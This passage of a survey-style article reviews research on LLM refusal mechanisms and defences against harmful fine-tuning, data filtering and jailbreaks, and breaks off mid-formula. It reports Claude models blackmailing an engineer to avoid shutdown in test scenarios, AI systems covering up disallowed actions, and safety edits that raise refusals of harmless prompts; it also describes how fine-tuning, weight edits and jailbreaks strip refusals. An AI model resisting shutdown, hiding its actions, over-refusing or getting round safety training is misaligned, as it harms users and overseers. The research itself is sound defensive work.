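To test whether detection heads drive refusal heads, the researchers ran each model on a harmless prompt but replaced the detection heads' output with their output on the matching harmful prompt. In five of the models, this alone reproduced 39–71% of the difference in refusal-head activity between the two prompts. In Llama-3-8B it reproduced only 18%, and the reverse substitution had almost no effect, so refusal in that model apparently depends on a more diffuse pathway or a different one.

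A developer can use the same map to strengthen refusals without further training. Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, also raised the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 50%. They re-ran an automated jailbreak attack against each edited model, and the share of safe responses rose from 43% to about 70% on average. The gain ranged from 8 percentage points for Guanaco, which started at 10%, to 40 for Qwen2.5.

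The average loss of accuracy was 1.7%, according to the paper, but five of the six models lost about three points or more on MMLU. Five of the six also refused more harmless prompts that sound risky. Mistral's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, a larger change than the paper's term "marginal" suggests. The rise is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that strengthening refusal also makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Strengthening more components did not always help. When the researchers scaled all three kinds in Llama-3, its rate of safe responses to plain harmful prompts fell from 100% to 91%.

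### When a model skips layers

Some systems save computation by letting individual tokens skip some layers. Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that this can damage safety far more than ability. FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B, scored 65.5% on MMLU, compared with 67.0% for the full model. But it responded harmfully to 41.67% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 8.33% for the full model.

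The researchers then made FlexiDepth run the skipped layers again, either while it read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or both.

| Skipped layers restored | Harmful responses to jailbreak prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Most of the protection against jailbreaks came from the layers' computation while the model processed the prompt. Restoring the layers only during that phase also more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts, so the model needed the full computation during both prompt processing and response generation to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

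Restoring one layer at a time narrowed the location further. In this test, the layer-skipping model gave harmful responses to 50.0% of the prompts. Restoring only layer 18, either in both phases or just while the model read the prompt, cut this to 21.9%, but restoring it only while the model wrote the answer left the rate at 50.0%. Layer 20 had the same effect as layer 18 when restored for the prompt, whereas layer 23 lowered the rate only to 46.9% and layer 32 didn't lower it. These percentages would fit a test of 32 prompts, in which 21.9% is seven harmful responses, so the exact ranking of layers may not mean much, though the large gap between layers 18 and 32 is more convincing.

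The model seems to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before these layers. Given one of each, a probe trained on layer 16 would score the harmful prompt higher about 95% of the time. Even so, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had hidden states at layer 20 that registered as harmful and still ended in a harmful answer. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases but left 170 other refusals in place, which suggests that a single layer can decide the outcome but usually doesn't.

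Li and Harris used these results to train a router that accounts for safety when selecting which layers to skip. It reduced harmful responses from 41.67% to 30.21% and refusals of harmless prompts from 12.0% to 4.0%, while using about a quarter less computation than FlexiDepth. But its MMLU score was lower, at 58.8%, and its harmful-response rate was still well above the full model's 8.33%.

### A narrow point that nobody planned

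An intervention that changes all the weights can therefore still create a narrow point, such as the refusal direction. This is worse than a designed chokepoint like an output classifier, which every answer has to pass, because the model answers by default when the refusal direction is missing or weak.

Someone who holds the weights can therefore remove refusals easily, without any examples of harmful answers. A chat user can't edit the network, but some jailbreak prompts weaken the same refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues examined one on a small Qwen model and found that it made harmful requests look much like harmless ones along the refusal direction. Developers can also weaken refusals by accident, as the layer-skipping models show. A team that checked only MMLU before releasing FlexiDepth would have seen a loss of 1.5 points and missed a fivefold rise in harmful responses.

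It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. Most of the models studied have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and many date from 2023 or 2024. Larger models may have more independent routes to refusal, as the cones in the Qwen family suggest. But training doesn't aim for this redundancy, and a developer who wants it would have to measure it.

### How far safety training carries over

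The best argument for safety training is that it can work in situations nobody anticipated. If a model working as an office assistant finds compromising emails and considers blackmail, a classifier for biological weapons won't catch it. A model that has learned not to blackmail people doesn't need a filter for that situation.

Whether the training carries over that far depends on how it was done. Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed this kind of test, in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, whereas the scenarios had the model acting on its own with tools. The trained behaviour also seemed partly tied to the Claude character. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more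 often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Training on scenarios similar to the tests worked poorly at first. About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well, totalling 30 million tokens, reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell to about 3% when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples. But this kind of training barely improved the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider that risky because the tests stop detecting a problem that is still there.

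A much less similar dataset did better. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no decision of its own to make. Three million tokens of this data matched the result of the 85 million, and the model also did better on the separate audits. The quality of the answers mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

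Training on material other than conversations also worked: documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained two models on different documents and then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, so what a model learns from safety training evidently depends on more than the examples in it.

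Other results are encouraging, at least for failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten such failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

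Anthropic's own experience has been more mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Training can also fix a problem only in the situations developers test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after training on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on scenarios like the test.

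Models that reliably refuse harmful requests in English give more harmful answers in other languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) looked for the cause in three models and eight languages. In all three models, the internal features that best predicted whether an answer would be harmful were strongest in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, these features overlapped with those representing the prompt's language, so suppressing them could also change the language of the answer. In Gemma, the two sets of features were mostly separate. English had the least in common with the other languages, even though most earlier attempts to transfer safety between languages started from it.

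## Hardening the weights against later fine-tuning

Safety training protects a model only while its weights stay roughly as the developer left them. A developer that releases the weights has one chance to prepare them, and whoever downloads them then chooses what to train on and for how long. Open release is therefore the hardest test for an intervention spread across the weights.

Many researchers have tried to make models resist harmful fine-tuning before release, usually testing the result against one attack of a fixed length. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) consider this test too easy. Drawing on earlier work on attacking machine-learning systems, they point out that few real attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Qi and colleagues had already found that changes as small as a new random seed could overturn the published conclusions about two prominent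 defences, RepNoise and TAR. *TamperBench* (2026), which stress-tests open-weight models, found current defences of this kind largely unsuccessful.

### Two aims and four loss functions

Harmful fine-tuning succeeds only if the model complies with harmful requests and remains capable enough to be useful. A defence can try to prevent either. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences. Twelve try to keep harmful behaviour hard to learn, which the researchers call anchoring. The other three rely on self-destruction, where the model can learn the behaviour, but doing so is supposed to ruin its general ability.

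Nearly all of them add something to an ordinary training loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones well. The formulas also use two other losses. $L_h$ is low when the model predicts harmful answers well, so an attacker wants to reduce it. $L_c$ is low when the model does well on general tasks. $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Zloczower and colleagues found four basic forms.

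One form trains the model to stay safe under a disturbance of limited size:

$$L = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the disturbance, $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances that the defence prepares for, and $\lambda$ sets how much general ability counts. The disturbance can also apply to the hidden states instead of the weights, as it does in a defence called Vaccine. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write Vaccine's shift at layer $l$ as

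$$\delta_l = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l \rVert}$$

where $g_l$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\rho$ is the length of the shift. The three-token example from earlier gives an idea of the effect. At the hidden state (2, 0), the model refuses with probability 0.87. A shift of length 1 in the worst direction lowers that to 0.61, and Vaccine would train the model until it refused reliably there too. But a shift of length 2 in the same direction lowers the probability to 0.27, and training against shifts of length 1 guarantees nothing at that distance.

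Another form tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on:

$$L = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$$

Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. $R_{\text{purge}}$ is large when the hidden states for harmful text still have usable structure. RepNoise, for example, pushes those hidden states towards random noise. It can only disrupt representations that exist when the developer applies it, and later training can build new ones.

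Look-ahead defences simulate the attack during training and penalise its result:

$$L = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

Booster simulates a single harmful step and sets $R$ to the amount by which that step reduces the harmful loss. Suppose the harmful loss is 2.0 and one simulated step lowers it to 1.6, a drop of 0.4. Booster might train the model until the same step lowers it only to 1.95, a drop of 0.05. If every later step also made an eighth of the original progress, an attacker would be delayed, needing eight times as many steps. A low $R$ doesn't guarantee even this delay, because $R$ measures only the first step.

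The same form can make the model self-destruct if $R$ rewards a different outcome. CTRAP also simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, but it trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

The last form ties harmful learning directly to the loss of general ability, without simulating an attack:

$$L = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$$

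SEAM does this by making the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss, $g_h$ and $g_c$, point in opposing directions. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the harmful loss changes the capability loss by about $-\eta \, g_h \cdot g_c$. If $g_h$ = (1, 0) and $g_c$ = (-0.8, 0.6), a step of size 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the capability loss by about 0.08. Again, this holds near the released weights, and the gradients are not guaranteed to stay opposed once the attacker has moved the weights further away.

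All four forms therefore prepare the model for only a limited version of the attacker, and nobody enforces the protection after release. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can enforce a constraint throughout training, as Lu and colleagues do by holding the final hidden state in place. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a compromise in which users can train most of the released weights but the provider protects a small safety-critical set, for instance by encrypting it. Users would then be unable to change that set, but the release would be less open.

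Combining defences takes more computation and has not clearly helped. Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine with Booster, and each training step took about four times as much computation as in ordinary safety training. After an attack, the model trained with both gave answers that scored lowest for harm on OpenAI's moderation service, but the model trained with Booster alone refused more often. With ten test prompts and one run per method, neither difference is good evidence that one method is better.

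### Seventy-two attacks on defended models

If each defence covers only a limited attack, its protection should wear off as fine-tuning continues. To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defences to four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning prepare the model for disturbances of limited size, and VAA emphasises the safety examples that the model handles worst. Booster and CTRAP simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, with the aim that any fine-tuning that undoes this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

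The researchers then fine-tuned every defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples, for three passes. They did this at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, for 72 runs in total. For comparison, they attacked the undefended models in the same way. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was a score from 0 to 1 for how useful the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts would be. Capability was the average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests.

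Harmfulness was higher after fine-tuning than at release in all 72 runs. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Since a rise of 0.022 hardly matters, the comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences lowered final harmfulness by at most 0.013. In most runs the rise came within the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so the defences often did little to delay it either.

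The attacker also usually didn't have to give up much capability. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while capability increased from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP is meant to make an attacked model collapse, but with it Zephyr's harmfulness still rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and its capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

VAA was the exception. On Zephyr it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate, but the model's capability before any attack was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Guessing on a four-option question scores 0.25, so VAA had removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. The attack at the highest learning rate lowered capability further, to 0.378. On Qwen3 with VAA, at that learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455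 to 0.255, about the level of guessing. Self-destruction defences are meant to produce this outcome, although VAA wasn't designed to.

The study has several limits, most of which concern how far its results generalise. Each run used a single random seed, and every attack used the same data and objective. The researchers varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples the attacker had. They tested none of the defences that purge harmful information, and they adapted SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove biology knowledge, to preserve refusals instead. They also used the capability questions to help choose the settings for some defences. The attacks were limited to three passes, so VAA might or might not hold on Zephyr under a longer one. The attack was also simple and didn't adapt to any of the defences, so a determined attacker could presumably do better.

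### Training against longer attacks

One response is that the simulated attacks were too short. Booster looks one step ahead, and TAR typically looks ahead a few dozen. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER that looks 300 steps ahead. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the real model to respond safely both with and without that change:

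$$L = \alpha \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe responses to harmful prompts, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the experiments. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would be too slow, so PATCHER uses each $\delta$ for 1,000 defence steps. It repeats this cycle 15 times, which takes 4,500 attack steps instead of 4.5 million.

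The paper also gives a mathematical reason for looking further ahead. Suppose the simulated attack lasts $n$ steps and the real one lasts $N$. If the real attack is at least as long, then under some smoothness assumptions the relative error in the training signal is at most about

$$\eta \, \big( a N + b \, (N - n) \big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the shape of the two losses. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term. The first term grows with $N$ whatever the defender does, and the attacker chooses $N$.

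In the main experiment, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of a small Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The table shows what percentage of harmful prompts from three test sets got a fully harmful answer afterwards.

| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
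| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER cut the rates by 53–68% compared with ordinary safety training, while Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than ordinary safety training. TAR may have done worse partly because the researchers shortened its training run to keep the budgets similar. PATCHER gave little protection when it simulated only 50 steps ahead. It improved quickly up to 300 steps, after which the gains diminished.

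The size of the advantage depends on which model grades the answers. The table uses Qwen3-Max. When four other models graded the same experiment, PATCHER still came first, but its average rate was only about 22–27% below that of ordinary safety training. The advantage also shrank on larger models and unfamiliar data. On Llama3-8B, PATCHER's rate on AdvBench was 56.4%. On the small Qwen model, when the harmful examples came from a different dataset, its rate was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Under some other training settings, more than 60% of harmful prompts succeeded, and in one test ordinary safety training did slightly better than PATCHER.

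The extra time and memory required are modest. Training took 2.25 hours instead of 1.00 and used 44 GB of memory instead of 35. A version that runs the attack and the defence at the same time took 1.55 hours but needed 91 GB in total.

PATCHER kept its lead when attackers trained for more steps on the same small dataset, which partly answers Zloczower and colleagues. However, its protection weakened as the dataset grew, and 200 harmful examples among 800 maths problems are a much milder attack than 9,000 harmful examples alone. The result supports simulating longer attacks, but it doesn't show that the protection would survive the attacks in the 72 runs.

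### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences leave the model's harmful capabilities in place and try to stop people from bringing them out. A developer can instead keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns language and facts. This intervention is still distributed, since it affects whatever weights would have stored the knowledge. But an attacker then has to use fine-tuning to teach the model something new, which is harder than reviving what it already knows.

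In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A quick keyword search first flags documents that contain at least two terms drawn from 24,453 papers on the unwanted topics. A small classifier then reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. About 92% of the pretraining documents skip the classifier. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

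The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' performance on general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

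The researchers measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

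They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of the comparison methods was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about other subjects quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models, because those articles don't contain the facts the models lack.

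It is less clear how much this would hinder a real attacker. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be even harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or of what quality.

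### When the prompt supplies the facts

Filtering doesn't help if the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could also do well whenever the dangerous information is easy to find. The researchers note that such a model may add little danger, because its user could have run the same search.

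Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. The combination also resisted some attacks that worked on either method alone. But no defence worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could leave dual-use biology out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that only trusted researchers can search. The provider would then control access to the knowledge at a single point, and could vary that access between customers as easily as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can be varied.

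Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the models were sometimes less resistant to jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to comply needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning how to do certain things, but it can't replace training a model not to deceive or blackmail people.

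Adding false information did not work as a substitute for removing true information. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text and misses dangerous passages in documents that look harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. In one version, the model still sees the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces those tokens. For the same loss of medical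 ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

The effect grew with scale. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times as robust to harmful fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. They found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse questions about the filtered subject better than unfiltered models did, despite having less knowledge of it.

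Filters depend on accurate labels, and some unwanted text always gets through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that directs the unwanted knowledge into designated weights during training, so that the developer can delete the knowledge by removing those weights. The method deliberately creates a narrow point in the network, which refusal training can do by accident. It worked well even when some labels were wrong and damaged other knowledge less than filtering did, but it made training less efficient.

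The documents that a filter removes can also serve as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out the most medical 20% of their pretraining text and used the most medical quarter of that material for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on a batch of medical text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c \, \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

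Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it makes the model predict the text worse, and $c$ controls the strength of this effect. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles an attacker then had to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The researchers applied RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, to the filtered model.

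| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model required about 20 times as much fine-tuning, with almost no loss on general text and a moderate loss on biology. RMU's advantage over filtering alone was small at every model size. The largest model used slightly different settings from the others, so the trend across sizes may partly reflect that difference.

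A test of suppression can be misleading if it doesn't include fine-tuning. In a side experiment, Glarou and Jaggi shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients between ordinary training and suppression. In one model, this raised the loss on medical text three times as much as keeping separate averages did, which made the suppression look much stronger. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model needed less fine-tuning to recover than the version with separate averages.

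Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every method in the comparison failed during the researchers' attacks. These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical articles, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model nearly seven times larger could answer questions about specific facts. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it learns much medicine. In line with this, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones at the end of the attack, well after they had caught up at predicting the articles. By then, however, they were no worse at the questions than the token-filtered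 models.

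## Holding the final hidden state in place during fine-tuning

Most of the defences in the previous section had to work after the developer had lost control of the weights. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can instead add a term to the loss and keep it there throughout training. Lu and colleagues argue that this term should hold the final hidden state in place, and they call their method Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR).

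They argue that a large model has far more weights than any one behaviour needs, so many settings of the weights produce the same answers. A rule that excludes some of those settings leaves others open. But under every setting, the model still scores possible next tokens from the final hidden state.

### Constraints that training got around

To test the claim about redundancy, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising the distance between the current weights and the original ones, as defences such as Lisa do. The harmful score rose from 8 at step 60 to 73 at step 600, while the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Ordinary training on film-review sentences, without any penalty, moved the weights by more than 2. A distance limit that allowed ordinary customers to fine-tune would therefore be much too loose to stop this attack.

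Penalising changes in the hidden states at all layers failed in a similar way. Between steps 120 and 480, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59, while the average drift of the hidden states stayed near 35, again less than in harmless training. This shows that a small average drift doesn't keep a model safe. But because the drift was averaged over layers, it could have grown in the last layer while shrinking elsewhere.

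The researchers also restricted training to a small, random part of the weight changes normally available. The harmful score still ended above 65 in all eight trials. The eight resulting weight changes were almost at right angles to each other, but this is less telling than the success of every trial, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always are.

Lu and colleagues also prove that such a restriction almost never blocks harmful training completely. Let $G$ be the gradient of the harmful loss for one weight matrix, and let $a$ be the random direction that training may use. The first step is zero only if $Ga = 0$, which has probability zero unless $G$ itself is zero. The proof guarantees very little, because it would also apply to almost any other loss and the permitted step might be tiny.

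These results count against defences that block a few harmful directions and allow the rest. *AsFT* instead proposes restricting training to a narrow region around a safe direction, defined as the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model. It starts from the observation that changes at right angles to this direction quickly damage safety, which is consistent with the eight trials. Lu and colleagues didn't test AsFT, so their experiments leave open whether a strict enough constraint on the weights could work.

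### The penalty

Before fine-tuning, the provider picks a few harmful prompts, which the paper calls safety anchors. It runs them through the aligned model and stores the final hidden state at the end of each prompt, which the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. The main experiments used eight anchors, drawn at random from a pool of 24 questions about subjects such as money laundering and car theft.

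At each training step, the provider calculates the ordinary loss on the customer's examples, runs the anchors through the current model, and adds a penalty for any movement away from the stored states:

$$L = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_k) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_k$ is an anchor, $K$ is the number of anchors, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the stored state and $h_\theta$ is the current one. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the customer's loss. The provider doesn't have to read the customer's data or decide which examples are harmful.

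In the three-token example from earlier, suppose the aligned model's state for a single anchor is (2, 0), where it refuses with probability 0.87. Fine-tuning on harmful examples pulls the state towards (1, 1), where "refuse" and "comply" are equally likely. The squared distance is 2, so with $\lambda$ = 50 the move would add 100 to the loss, much more than learning the harmful examples could subtract. A drift to (1.9, 0.1) would add only 1, and would lower the probability of refusal only to 0.84.

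A simple bound explains why closeness matters more at this layer than at earlier ones. If the final state moves by a distance $d$, the gap between the logits of two tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by at most

$$d \, \lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$$

In the example, "refuse" scores 2 higher than "comply", and their vectors are about 1.41 apart. The state must move at least 2 / 1.41, or about 1.41, before the scores are equal, which is the distance from (2, 0) to (1, 1). This bound requires the token vectors to stay fixed, so the provider has to keep the unembedding frozen. An earlier layer has no such simple bound, because training can change the later layers to amplify a small difference.

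In a test on film reviews, the harmful score was 67.8 without the penalty, 5.8 with $\lambda$ = 50, 7.2 with 100 and 4.1 with 200. Accuracy fell from 94.6% without the penalty to 94.2% at $\lambda$ = 50 and 92.9% at 200. Setting $\lambda$ to 5 or less gave too little protection, but values from 10 to 100 worked reasonably well, so a provider wouldn't need to tune it carefully.

### Results on mixed data

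In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The rest came from one of four tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news stories, school mathematics, or general instructions (for which they had only 700 examples in total). They then measured the harmful score on 1,000 new harmful prompts. The table gives averages over the four tasks and, for general instructions, uses the win rate against a reference model as the accuracy.

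| Defence | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| SBR | 5.68 | 78.17 |

Vaccine and Booster act only before the customer's training begins, so they don't use the provider's control over that training. Lisa and DeepAlign, which keeps the probabilities of the first few answer tokens close to the aligned model's, are fairer comparisons. SBR still had a much lower harmful score than either. SBR's accuracy was within a point of the undefended model's on three tasks and about two points higher on general instructions, a difference of about two prompts out of 105. DeepAlign was more accurate than SBR on mathematics, with 88.0% compared with 82.6%.

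SBR's score changed little as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 30%, staying between 4.1 and 8.2 on Llama, between 5.4 and 6.5 on Qwen2.5-7B, and between 4.2 and 10.3 on Gemma-1.1-7B. On Llama, SBR also kept working through 50 passes over the data, whereas the other defences failed within ten. Lu and colleagues also tried a backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. On prompts with the trigger, the harmful score was 65.7 without a defence, 16.9 with DeepAlign and 4.7 with SBR.

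Eight anchors added only 7% overhead to training. A single random anchor lowered the harmful score to about 6. Using 16 or more anchors added 18–39% overhead without much benefit.

### Why it has to be the last layer

The layer comparison is the most direct evidence for the chokepoint argument. Lu and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty at each even-numbered layer of Llama, which has 32 layers. With the penalty at layer 2, the harmful score was 76.8, worse than with no defence. The score fell slowly with depth to 55.9 at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8 at layer 32. They attribute this to later layers rebuilding whatever the constraint removed.

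The comparison may be flawed because hidden states usually grow larger through the network, so a penalty with the same $\lambda$ would be weaker at early layers. The paper doesn't describe adjusting $\lambda$ for this. The weaker penalty probably can't explain the drop between layers 30 and 32, which is far too abrupt.

Independent experiments with a different method support the same conclusion. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each, then copied the original model's hidden states into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. In each model they found a depth at which this restored refusals. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning, but refusals again fell almost to zero in all six models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which refusals could be restored had moved from layer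 15 to layer 27 or 28.

Even freezing everything except the last one or two layers wasn't enough to preserve refusal in four of the six models, which refused at most 13% of harmful prompts afterwards. The other two, both from the OLMo family, kept between 33% and 96% of their refusals. In most of the models, then, changing only the last layer or two was enough to undo refusal, which is a good reason to put the constraint after those layers.

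Freezing can still protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by mistake. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the partly frozen Llama model refused 74–92% of harmful prompts. At 15% it refused only 8–14%, so an attacker can get around the protection by adding more harmful examples.

### Constraining the scores instead

A provider could also constrain the logits. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, do this for a handful of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot". They penalise changes in those tokens' logits at every position of the customer's own examples:

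$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( z_{t,k} - z^{\text{orig}}_{t,k} \right)^2$$

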